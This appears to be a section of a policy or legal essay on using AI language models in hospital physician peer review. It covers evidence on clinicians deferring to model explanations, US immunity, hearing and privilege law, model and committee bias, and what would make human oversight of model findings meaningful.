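In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other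 two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). Those who saw the ranked list followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which its answers and explanations were of the same quality in all three formats, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage.

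*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that good suggestions from a model helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Sánchez warns that an explanation can increase trust in a model without making its mistakes easier to spot.

A model's reasons may be more useful after a reviewer has formed a view. In the case of the aortic tear, a reviewer could read the record up to the woman's first discharge, in a batch that included unflagged charts, and write a verdict. The reviewer would then see the model's criticism, which would quote the triage nurse's word "tearing", and could change the verdict. The committee would have both versions and could ask whether the quotation justified the change.

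## Law, confidentiality and the doctor's right to a hearing

In the case of the aortic tear, the committee's file could now hold a reviewer's first verdict, a model's criticism and a second verdict. US law affects whether the physician can challenge this material, whether he can sue the people who relied on it, and whether the patient's lawyers can read it. The rules for human reviewers are mostly settled, but Congress passed the main federal statutes long before hospitals had language models, and no published ruling seems to apply them to AI output in peer review. How the rules apply to AI therefore has to be inferred.

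### Why reviewers have immunity

Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in a local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in a peer review that threatened his privileges at the town's only hospital, and he resigned before it finished. He sued under antitrust law, arguing that they had used the review to get rid of a competitor. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled, as the law requires. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour because Oregon had not actively supervised the hospital's decisions.

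Congress passed the *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* before the case ended. It found that the threat of triple damages was discouraging doctors from reviewing each other. It also wanted to stop incompetent physicians from moving to another state where their record was unknown. The Act therefore protects reviewers from damages and requires hospitals to report serious actions.

The protection applies if the reviewers acted against a physician's privileges:

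1. in the reasonable belief that this would further the quality of care;
2. after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
3. after adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances; and
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts they then knew justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met all four tests, so the doctor has to show that they probably failed one. LSU's *Good Faith or Objective Standard* explains that courts apply these tests objectively. A committee that follows the required procedure can keep its immunity even if some members acted in bad faith, and a well-meaning committee can lose it if its procedure was badly flawed. The American Medical Association says instead that organisations found to have conducted bad-faith reviews do not receive immunity. If courts ignore motive, the association's statement is true only where the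 bad faith also made the hospital fail one of the tests.

In 2020, a Montana hospital revoked the privileges of Thomas Weiner, an oncologist. Hall Render's *Montana Supreme Court Affirms HCQIA Immunity for Hospital Peer Review* (2025) reports that the hospital's investigation found misdiagnoses, improper treatment and overprescribed narcotics. The investigation also concluded that chemotherapy had killed one patient, who turned out not to have lung cancer. The Montana Supreme Court upheld the hospital's immunity for its peer review.

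The Act does not block civil rights claims, or lawsuits that seek something other than damages, such as a court order. It also covers only reviews of physicians and dentists, so it would not apply to reviews of the ambulance crews and therapists whose records AI tools have checked.

Software vendors might share the immunity, because the 1986 Act protects anyone who assists the reviewers or works for them under contract. It also protects anyone who gives reviewers false information about a physician without knowing it is false, and a vendor would rarely know that its model had invented something. If courts accepted these readings, a doctor who lost privileges over an invented finding might be unable to recover damages from anyone.

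### Whether a model's summary is a reasonable effort

Suppose a model summarises 40 of the emergency physician's charts and flags his care as deficient in six, and the hospital proposes to restrict his privileges. The Act requires only a reasonable effort to obtain the facts, and committees already rely on staff to prepare files. Members would probably meet this requirement if they used the summary to find the relevant pages and then read those pages.

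Relying on the summary alone would be much harder to defend. Models sometimes invent details or overlook recorded facts, and a committee can catch these mistakes by checking the chart. The doctor's lawyer could argue that no reasonable committee would restrict someone's practice without checking it. The committee would also need to speak to the doctor, who may know of something like the display problem in the aortic case.

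The hospital and its reviewers could keep their immunity even if they relied on an inaccurate summary, because the fourth test depends on what the reviewers knew after a reasonable effort. The doctor would have to show that trusting the summary was unreasonable, and the tool's error rate would probably be the best evidence. If the hospital had tested the model on its own charts, the results could help either side, depending on how accurate the model was. A hospital that had never tested it would have little evidence that its trust was reasonable.

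### What the doctor can see and contest

A hospital can satisfy the third test by following a procedure in the 1986 Act. The hospital must tell the doctor what action it proposes and why, and allow at least 30 days to request a hearing. The hearing takes place at least 30 days after a second notice, which lists the hospital's witnesses. An arbitrator whom both sides accept can decide the matter, or the hospital can appoint a hearing officer or a panel, provided that no one it appoints is in direct economic competition with the doctor.

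At the hearing, the doctor can have a lawyer, call and cross-examine witnesses, and submit a written statement. They can also present any evidence that the hearing officer considers relevant, even if a court would not admit it. Afterwards, the doctor receives a written recommendation and a written decision, with the reasons for each.

This list does not include a right to obtain documents before the hearing, so the Act gives the doctor no express right to the model's output, the prompt or the error rate. If the hospital relied on the output, it would arguably have to say so when giving its reasons, but it could do so without handing over the output itself.

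A doctor under review could not cross-examine the model, but he could question the colleague who relied on it. He could ask whether the colleague opened the chart, who wrote the model's instructions, and whether the model was given the patient's outcome. The answers could matter a great deal, because a model's verdict may reverse when the record stops before the outcome, as Mistral AI's did in Bérar's herpes case. If the doctor knew that the model had been given the whole record, he could ask the hospital to run it again on a version that stops before the outcome. If the hospital presented only a printout and no witness who could explain it, he would have a stronger argument that the hearing was unfair.

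Refusing to share the prompt would not by itself end the hospital's immunity, since the Act also accepts other fair procedures. State law or the hospital's bylaws may give the doctor more protection. Under American Medical Association policy, reprinted in *Augmented Intelligence and Organized Medical Staff* (2024), hearing committees should consist of peers. The Act does not require this, and an arbitrator with no medical training would satisfy the Act.

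The Act requires a hearing only when a hospital takes adverse action against the doctor's privileges. The committee in the aortic case recommended coaching, so the physician's right to comment or appeal came only from hospital policy. A hospital can also suspend privileges without a hearing for up to 14 days during an investigation. It can suspend them immediately if a delay might put someone in imminent danger, provided that fair procedures follow.

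Most machine findings would therefore enter a doctor's OPPE data without a hearing. If they led to a proposed restriction two years later, the doctor would have to contest them all at once, possibly after the vendor had withdrawn the model. For a fair challenge, the hospital would need to keep the output, the prompt, the model version and the exact record the model read.

### Reports that follow the doctor

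A hospital must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank any action over a physician's competence or conduct that restricts the physician's privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a physician who gives up privileges while under investigation or in return for avoiding one. Hospitals must check the Data Bank when a physician applies for privileges and every two years after that. The physician can see a report and dispute its accuracy. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years.

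Because resigning during an investigation is reportable, it matters when an investigation begins. Remaley (2026) and colleagues at the law firm Horty Springer advise hospitals to reserve the word "investigation" for the formal process that the medical executive committee opens under the bylaws, and to call routine work "review" or "evaluation". Under this approach, a flag from an AI system would not start an investigation, so a doctor who resigned the next day would not have to be reported. A dashboard that labelled flagged doctors "under investigation" could cause an avoidable dispute.

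### Peer review privilege

Peer review privilege is a legal protection that keeps peer review records out of lawsuits. Presnell on Privileges' *Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* reports that all 50 states have some version of it. In *Liam Gannon, MD v. Copley Hospital Inc* (2025), the Vermont Superior Court quoted an earlier decision that described the privilege's purpose as promoting candour and "aggressive critiquing" by a provider's peers.

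Legal protection meant to encourage frank review fits machine output badly. Fear of a lawsuit does not change what software produces, and software is not a peer, so a court might see little reason to protect its output. The hospital's best reply would be that a prompt can reveal what committee members suspected, and that the output shows what they considered.

The details differ between states. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) notes that in California, a document from hospital administrators does not gain protection just by being put in a medical staff file. In Colorado, according to Mitchell-OBrien (2026) and colleagues at Horty Springer, a committee must register with the state and have written procedures that include hearing and appeal rights. A Colorado hospital that let software take over part of the review would still have to follow those procedures.

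State privilege often does not protect peer review records when someone sues under federal law. Joshua McCleary died in a Tennessee emergency department after a transfer from jail, and his estate brought federal claims and asked for the hospital's peer review records. In 2025, the court, like most federal courts, refused to recognise a federal peer review privilege. The hospital could not rely on the 1986 Act, because most courts hold that the Act's immunity from damages does not make records confidential.

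The other federal protection is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, now part of *The Public Health and Welfare*, Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It encourages hospitals to send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that study them and advise on prevention. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes:

- material that a hospital develops for reporting to a patient safety organisation and does report;
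- material that such an organisation develops for its own safety work; and
- the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's system for collecting and reporting this information.

The legal protection for patient safety work product excludes medical records and anything the hospital collects or keeps outside its patient safety evaluation system. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation does not make this material protected. A hospital that stored a model's assessment in the patient's chart would therefore risk losing the protection.

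The 2005 Act can also work against the doctor. It keeps protected analysis out of civil lawsuits and state disciplinary proceedings, with few exceptions. If a model's protected analysis supported the doctor, he might not be able to use it before the licensing board unless every provider identified in it agreed.

### Three recent rulings

None of the following cases involved AI, but they show how courts decide which documents to protect.

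In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Honorable William Anthony Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky considered two documents about a patient who fell on her way to the bathroom and broke her hip. One was an eight-page incident report from the day of the fall, and the other was a 40-page root cause analysis. The hospital had sent both to a patient safety organisation.

The court protected the whole root cause analysis, including its facts, because the hospital had prepared it for reporting and because it could improve safety. The patient could still seek the facts elsewhere, for instance by questioning witnesses. The court did not protect the incident report, because state rules required hospitals to track incidents and this hospital's policy required nurses to complete such a report before the end of the shift. Kentucky's peer review privilege did not apply either, because the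 report described what had happened without evaluating anyone's care.

In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (2026), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital network to disclose reports it had claimed were privileged. Audibert (2026), in *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection*, explains that the state privilege failed because the network did not show that its quality assurance committee had received and used the reports. The federal privilege failed because the network did not show that a patient safety organisation had received and reviewed them. Audibert notes that the network had relied on the part of the 2005 Act that protects deliberations and analysis, which does not mention reporting. Later courts may therefore disagree with the ruling on federal privilege.

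*In re Porche*, a Louisiana Court of Appeal case, arose from a mother's claim over her son's death. According to *The Peer Review Privilege* (Rodman and Schroer, 2026), the court protected documents about what the peer review committee did and thought as it reviewed the treatment, but not personnel documents containing facts the mother could obtain in other ways.

### Applying the rulings to machine output

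The table gives the most likely position for several kinds of output. Every entry is an inference, and state laws differ.

| Machine output | Likely position | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from a routine screen, before any committee acts | Doubtful | Kentucky incident report; *Adams* |
| SEP-1 result prepared for CMS | Not protected by the 2005 Act | Kentucky ruling on required records |
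| Facts extracted from a chart | The facts remain available from the chart | 2005 Act; *Porche* |
| Criticism that a committee requests and discusses | Probably protected by state privilege | *Porche* |
| Root cause analysis written for a patient safety organisation and sent to it | Protected, including the facts | Kentucky root cause analysis |
| Analysis by a patient safety organisation's own model | Probably protected | 2005 Act |

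The routine screen is the hardest case. Its flags appear automatically before the review, as the Kentucky incident report did, but unlike that report they evaluate the care, so a hospital could argue that they are the first step of peer review. This argument would be stronger if the committee had ordered the screen in writing and received its results, and weaker if administrators had installed the software to manage costs and shared the flags with the committee later.

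Charts that the model does not flag create a less obvious risk. The software that Marks and colleagues tested produced a probability and a reason for every case, flagged or not. If no committee reads the outputs for unflagged charts, a New York hospital could hardly show that its committee used them. A patient's lawyer might then obtain a document that gave a 40% chance of a missed diagnosis in a chart the hospital chose not to review. Routinely deleting these outputs would reduce the risk, but it would also destroy the evidence the hospital needs to measure what its screen misses. The committee could instead review a random sample of unflagged charts, which would support the hospital's claim to privilege and its estimate of the error rate, although the outputs outside the sample would still be exposed.

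Filippazzo (2026), also of Horty Springer, says that state privilege may protect OPPE reports prepared specifically for peer review or reappointment, but may not protect the documents they are based on. He advises hospitals to judge each document separately. It is less clear whether the 2005 Act could cover OPPE reports. The federal guidance that the Supreme Court of Kentucky quoted excludes records prepared to meet government agencies' requirements, but OPPE is mainly a requirement of a private accreditor.

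### Outside vendors

A hospital that sends charts and prompts to a vendor also has to consider whether it could lose peer review privilege. The law firm McGuireWoods warns that improper disclosure to third parties can waive that protection. Using a contractor for the committee's own work is not obviously improper, but the hospital would be in a better position if the contract said that the vendor was assisting peer review, required confidentiality and barred other uses of the data.

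Mitchell-OBrien and colleagues advise committees not to record peer review discussions, even to help write the minutes, because copies may remain on outside servers after the original is deleted. Some state laws also forbid hospitals to delete records of meetings. The advice concerns recordings, but a vendor's log of prompts and answers raises the same problem. A committee member who types "isn't this the third time he's missed one?" into a chatbot creates a written record of a remark that would never have appeared in the minutes.

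The 2005 Act is less strict about sharing, and lets a hospital disclose protected material for patient safety activities without waiving the privilege. A vendor could also seek certification as a patient safety organisation, which would bring its own analyses under the Act. To qualify, the vendor would need to have improving patient safety as its main activity, employ suitably qualified staff and hold contracts with more than one provider. A company that sold peer review software alongside billing tools might not meet the first condition.

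### Guidance on AI

Accreditors and professional bodies do not seem to have issued specific rules for AI in peer review. A resolution proposed to the American Medical Association in 2024 by its Oklahoma delegation would recognise that hospital medical staffs have a duty to protect safety as AI develops, but it does not mention AI in peer review. Existing association policy, which does not bind hospitals, gives medical staffs primary responsibility for peer review. Administrators who introduced a screening tool without the medical staff's agreement would go against that policy.

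One of the Joint Commission's new performance goals combines federal rules on privileges with aims such as monitoring competence, according to the law firm Polsinelli. A hospital could use AI for that monitoring but would still have to meet the existing requirements for ongoing and focused professional practice evaluation (OPPE and FPPE).

The health lawyer Dan Silverboard told Medical Economics (2026) that states were mainly regulating AI that supports clinical decisions and medical documentation. A tool used to review a doctor's care months later may fall outside such laws. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but that general laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection still apply.

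Discrimination law may be the most important of these for doctors. Pakull and colleagues found a preference for fluent text, and a model with that preference might mark down doctors who write in a second language. If a doctor could show that this amounted to discrimination by national origin, the 1986 Act would give the hospital no immunity from civil rights damages, and most federal courts would not keep the review confidential.

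## Arguments for keeping the judgement human

US law gives a doctor some protection against losing privileges unfairly, but it does not say how much of the judging a person must do. Many doctors want the judgement to stay human, which can mean three different things: a person signs the result, a person reaches an independent verdict, or the medical profession sets the standard for acceptable care. A hospital can have some of these without the others, as four possible arrangements for the aortic case show:

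| Arrangement | A person signs | A person reaches an independent verdict | The profession sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model applies a vendor's criteria, and the committee chair approves the finding without opening the chart | Yes | No | No |
| An arbitrator with no medical training studies the chart and applies the vendor's criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model applies criteria that emergency physicians wrote, and its verdict takes effect automatically | No | No | Yes |
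| An emergency physician judges the chart by the profession's standards before seeing the model's criticism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automated judgement has serious advocates in a related field. *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* proposes that algorithms decide whether insurers pay for treatment. The algorithms would have to decide as well as a national panel of experts, and accrediting bodies would review the test cases.

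An argument for one kind of human judgement may not support others. If someone should take responsibility for ending a clinician's career, that is a reason for a person to sign the decision, but it does not show that the person must make it without a model.

### What the record leaves out

The physician in the aortic case saw how the woman moved and how ill she looked, and he had other patients waiting. Charts record very little of this. Genovese and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic object that language models lack "lived clinical context". Weiss and Richman (2022), in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, similarly argue that the doctors best placed to investigate an error in a hospital are those who know the staff and facilities involved. A local reviewer might know, for example, that a scan after midnight requires calling a technician in from home.

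But human reviewers usually read the same record as the model, and an outside reviewer may never have visited the hospital. Their real advantage is that they can question the clinician, which is how the committee learned that his screen did not display the nurse's notes. Someone using a model could also ask the question and enter the answer, but they would first have to notice that something was missing.

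Models may be weak at judging whether an answer is missing something. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which five models rated answers to patients' medical questions. On average, the models agreed with clinicians 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% of the time on whether it left something out. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

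Reviewers with local knowledge can also excuse bad habits. If nobody in a department reads the triage notes, a reviewer from that department may think it normal to ignore them. The American Association for Physician Leadership says that committees should hold doctors to national standards of care, which an outsider could apply too.

The argument from context is therefore a good reason for someone to speak to the clinician before making a finding, but a much weaker reason to use a human reviewer who reads only the chart.

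### Who answers for the decision

*An Epidemic of Racism in Peer Review* (Welch and Hoffler, 2022) describes a young specialist who lost his post after his department chair began a review of his cases. Two years later he still could not find work. It seems wrong for nobody to be accountable for a decision with such consequences, and software cannot be held accountable.

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make the best case for keeping the judgement human, though they were writing about treatment. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they expect AI to do more diagnostic work, but think a clinician must take responsibility for the risk of acting on a diagnosis. In their view, people can truly take responsibility for a decision only if they have thought it through and have a personal stake in the outcome.

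Peer reviewers often have little at stake. They are usually immune from damages, and a mistaken finding hurts the colleague under review far more than it hurts them. Parsons and Rodman also think that doctors choose more carefully when they expect to see the patient again. Reviewers expect to see the colleague again, but this could just as easily make them too lenient. A physician quoted in The Hospitalist considers leniency "more insidious" than harshness.

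Accountability does not require unaided judgement. A surgeon who operates with a robot is still responsible for the operation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, November 2026) reported that the American Medical Association had given physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. This is sensible, but each of them might blame the others if a finding turned out to be wrong.

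An opinion article by Sokol, which Sánchez cites, offers a more practical test. Doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation for reasons other than that the machine made it, and they should record those reasons. This demands much more than a signature. In the aortic case, a committee member could pass the test by pointing to the word "tearing" and explaining why it should have changed the physician's plan, even if a model had found the word.

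### A hearing before people who know the work

American Medical Association policy calls for hearing committees made up of peers. An emergency physician knows how many patients with back pain arrive in a shift and how few of them have a torn aorta, and so should be better than a layperson at telling an understandable missed diagnosis from a careless one. Weiss and Richman add that reviewers need accurate information about what went wrong, and that doctors are more likely to give it to colleagues they trust.

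Those colleagues can also be friends or rivals. Weiss and Richman point out that unpaid committee members may have to make career-ending decisions about friends, former classmates and doctors who send them patients. The specialist in Welch and Hoffler's account had begun to outperform the chair who started the review, though they tell only the doctor's side. The Hospitalist notes that there are no data on how common such cases are, because most bad-faith reviews happen behind closed doors. It also quotes Weiss, as chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, saying that he had not seen hospitals target independent doctors.

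An AI model does not compete with the doctors it reviews, but the people who choose the charts and write its instructions may. If a rival picked out a surgeon's 40 worst outcomes, even a perfectly neutral model could produce a damning report. Using reviewers from another hospital would be a simpler way to guard against rivalry, though they would lack some local knowledge.

The argument for peer judgement is about who hears the doctor and decides the case. A panel of peers could consider a model's analysis and still hold a fair hearing, as long as the doctor could see and dispute the analysis.

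### Whether reviewers would lose their skill

Physicians learn from the cases they review. One who has read about the missed aortic tear will probably check the triage notes more carefully on the next shift. *Rethinking peer review in medicine*, an editorial about journal manuscripts, warns that reviewers who leave the hard work to AI may become worse at judging for themselves. Doctors have the same worry about clinical work. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says of clinicians who depend on the technology, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

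Sánchez searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopy. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

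This result is worrying, but the study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The result also applies only loosely to peer review. Endoscopists watch a moving image, often several times a day, and have to spot a growth before it passes out of view. Reviewers read charts slowly and only occasionally, and they rarely find out whether they were right. It isn't clear that practice makes reviewers better. In the study by Forster and colleagues, experience of peer review did not predict how harshly physicians rated cases, though harshness is not a direct measure of accuracy.

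At the event Tanner covered, the surgeon Nabil Chehade said that medicine had been through this before. He had worried that younger surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they do not need to. But the technology had to improve a great deal first. Until models can review care without supervision, hospitals will need people who can recognise a bad criticism.

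How much reviewers learn depends heavily on what the hospital delegates. If a model only chooses the charts, reviewers may learn more per hour, because more of the charts they read will contain a mistake. If the model also writes the verdict, reviewers get less practice at judging cases. But they could keep practising by judging some cases unaided, and Sánchez suggests regular checks of how well clinicians perform without AI. Doctors can also learn from a case at a conference, whether a person or a model judged it.

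### The challenge to professional self-regulation

Weiss and Richman set out the advantages of review by local peers, but they also make the strongest case against leaving it to them. They argue that society let doctors police themselves because only doctors knew enough to tell good care from bad. Now nurses and other professionals have expertise that doctors lack, electronic records hold the facts, and algorithms increasingly diagnose and recommend treatment. Doctors are therefore losing their monopoly on knowledge, which was the main justification for letting only doctors judge each other.

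Software also covers far more care than a committee does. Weiss and Richman estimate that a committee examines perhaps a few dozen bad outcomes a month, while software that checks medication orders monitors thousands of inputs a day. They expect AI to eventually end peer review.

Their premise has become stronger since 2022. Parsons and Rodman, who want doctors to stay in charge of treatment, accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But diagnosing the patient is a different task from judging the doctor. A very good model might estimate that a woman with sudden pain between her shoulder blades had a 2% chance of an aortic tear. Whether a doctor is at fault for not ordering a scan at 2% depends on how much risk, radiation and expense people will accept, which greater diagnostic accuracy cannot settle.

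This reply helps doctors less than it might seem to, because if the standard is partly a choice about risk, the patients who bear the risk should also have a say in it. The proposal for insurers' decisions includes input from patients, but the 2024 resolution proposed to the American Medical Association argues that medical societies, clinical experts and specialists in health information should set the standard for using AI in their own fields. In peer review, that would let the profession set the rules for the tools used to check its own work.

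Weiss and Richman also raise the problem of AI-guided care. They compare the AI to an uncooperative physician whose logic nobody can follow. If a doctor took its advice and the patient came to harm, colleagues might be unable to tell whether the advice had been sound. They suggest that the medical staff could call in programmers, much as hospitals ask engineers to inspect a pump after an accident.

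Their argument against review by doctors alone is convincing. It does not show that a machine should decide, because two of the advantages they see in local review, knowledge of the setting and candour between colleagues, do not depend on doctors knowing more medicine than software does.

### Whether machines are more impartial

*Breaking the gatekeepers*, an article about research funding, makes a better case for Vizient's claim that algorithms can be impartial. It argues that designers can hide an applicant's identity from a model, measure its bias and adjust the model, whereas committees rarely correct their biases even when they know about them.

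Human systems for judging doctors do produce unequal results. MDDUS (2023) reports that over five years, 0.41% of ethnic minority doctors in the UK were referred to the medical regulator, compared with 0.22% of white doctors. *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication* found that ethnic minority doctors made up 44% of doctors who reached a hearing but 31% of those on the register. At the hearing, ethnicity made no detectable difference to how serious the outcome was.

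Much of the UK disparity seems to arise before the hearing, but that does not prove the hearings were fair. If employers had referred ethnic minority doctors on weaker evidence, a fair panel should have treated them more leniently on average.

American evidence also suggests that bias can arise before a case reaches a committee. *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems* found that female, Asian and African American physicians each had a disproportionate share of reports about a lack of communication. White physicians and male physicians had a disproportionate share of reports about omitted procedures and physical intimidation. In California, according to Simas & Associates' *License Discipline Data Shows Racial Bias*, complaints against Black and Latino doctors were more likely to lead to an investigation, and the investigations were more likely to end in discipline. A model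 that judged only the cases that reach a committee could not correct bias in which cases were reported or investigated.

Unequal rates alone do not establish bias. The Medical Board of California's *Notice of Report Release* states that the researchers behind the state's figures could not determine what caused the differences. Welch and Hoffler argue that racism is widespread in hospital peer review, but they rely on legal history and anonymised cases and give no rates. In *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*, 12 of 15 studies found that men were more likely than women to face discipline, but few people would conclude from this alone that regulators are prejudiced against men.

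Models can be biased too. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which language models recommended better treatment for white patients than for Black patients with identical clinical information, and another that found bias against people who write in African American English.

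These studies concern the identity of patients, and a model might treat the identity of a doctor under review differently. Removing the doctor's name would help, but the style of the notes could still reveal something about who wrote them. Comments about the doctor can also be biased. *Beyond the Scores*, a controlled study of trainees, found that assessors gave men and women similar scores but showed gender bias in their written comments. A model that read such comments in a doctor's monitoring file could absorb the bias even if the file omitted the doctor's sex.

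The better argument for machines is that their bias is easier to measure. A hospital could change only the doctor's name or medical school in a set of charts and see whether the verdicts change. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* describes a similar method, in which three physicians compared GPT-4o's answers to pairs of questions that differed only in details such as the patient's age or ethnicity.

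Suppose a reviewer faults 20% of cases from one group of doctors and 25% of equally good cases from another. A hospital would need about 1,100 cases from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A committee that reviewed 200 cases a year, half from each group, would take 11 years to collect them, while a model could judge that many altered charts in a day or so. Although the test would reveal only the biases that somebody thought to look for, a committee could hardly run it on itself.

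People can correct some of their biases without machines. The UK regulator, the GMC, has been pressing employers to refer doctors more fairly. The share of employers whose figures suggest excess referrals by ethnicity or place of qualification has fallen from 5.6% to 2.9%. Better assessment forms may also help. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites one study in which female trainees received lower ratings on 7 of 25 skills, and another, of 14,376 assessments, that found no gender difference. The paper suggests the design of the assessment tool may explain the contrast.

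There is no good reason to assume that a model is more impartial than a committee, although a hospital could detect bias much sooner in a model than in a committee.

### What would make a human final say real

Most hospitals that adopt these tools will probably promise that a person makes the final decision. But reviewers often shift towards a machine's answer, and a reviewer who nearly always follows it adds little protection.

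Suppose a model makes 200 criticisms in a year, half of them valid and half mistaken. If reviewers accept three-quarters of them regardless of merit, they will reject 25 mistaken criticisms and 25 valid ones. The hospital could get the same result by discarding 50 criticisms at random.

The doctors who received the other 75 mistaken criticisms may even be worse off than if nobody had signed them, because each finding now looks like a colleague's considered judgement. If a finding contributed to a doctor losing privileges, a court would start by presuming that the reviewers had acted reasonably.

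Sánchez notes that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The reviewer would need time, information and authority for their final say to be useful.

Reviewers need enough time to read the chart, which typically took physicians five minutes in the study by Marks and colleagues. A committee with 30 findings to approve in an hour has two minutes for each, and no time to hear from the doctor under review. Committee members are often unpaid, so a hospital may have to pay them or send them fewer cases. Either would use up some of the savings from the software.

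Reviewers need the chart itself and the clinician's account, because a model's summary may leave out the fact that would clear the doctor. They also need the tool's error rate on the hospital's own cases, which even a careful reviewer could not work out from single cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial sepsis model before anyone tested it independently. According to Sánchez, the test found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have known how badly the model was performing overall.

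Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the model without taking on extra work. If they had to justify only their disagreements in writing, agreeing would always be easier, so a hospital should ask for reasons in both cases. The medical staff should also be able to suspend the tool. Weiss and Richman suggest monitoring new AI systems for a trial period, as hospitals do with new doctors under FPPE. Their suggestion was meant for systems that treat patients, but it would suit a system that reviews doctors equally well.

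Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinician reviewers overrule the model, but warns that the figure is ambiguous. A rate near zero could mean that the reviewers are inattentive or that the model is very good, while a high rate could reflect vigilance or fatigue from false alarms. Planted errors would help the hospital distinguish between these explanations, since it would know which criticisms deserved rejection.

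A hospital that could not do all this for every case could do it only for findings against a named doctor, provided that people still read a sample of the cases the model cleared.
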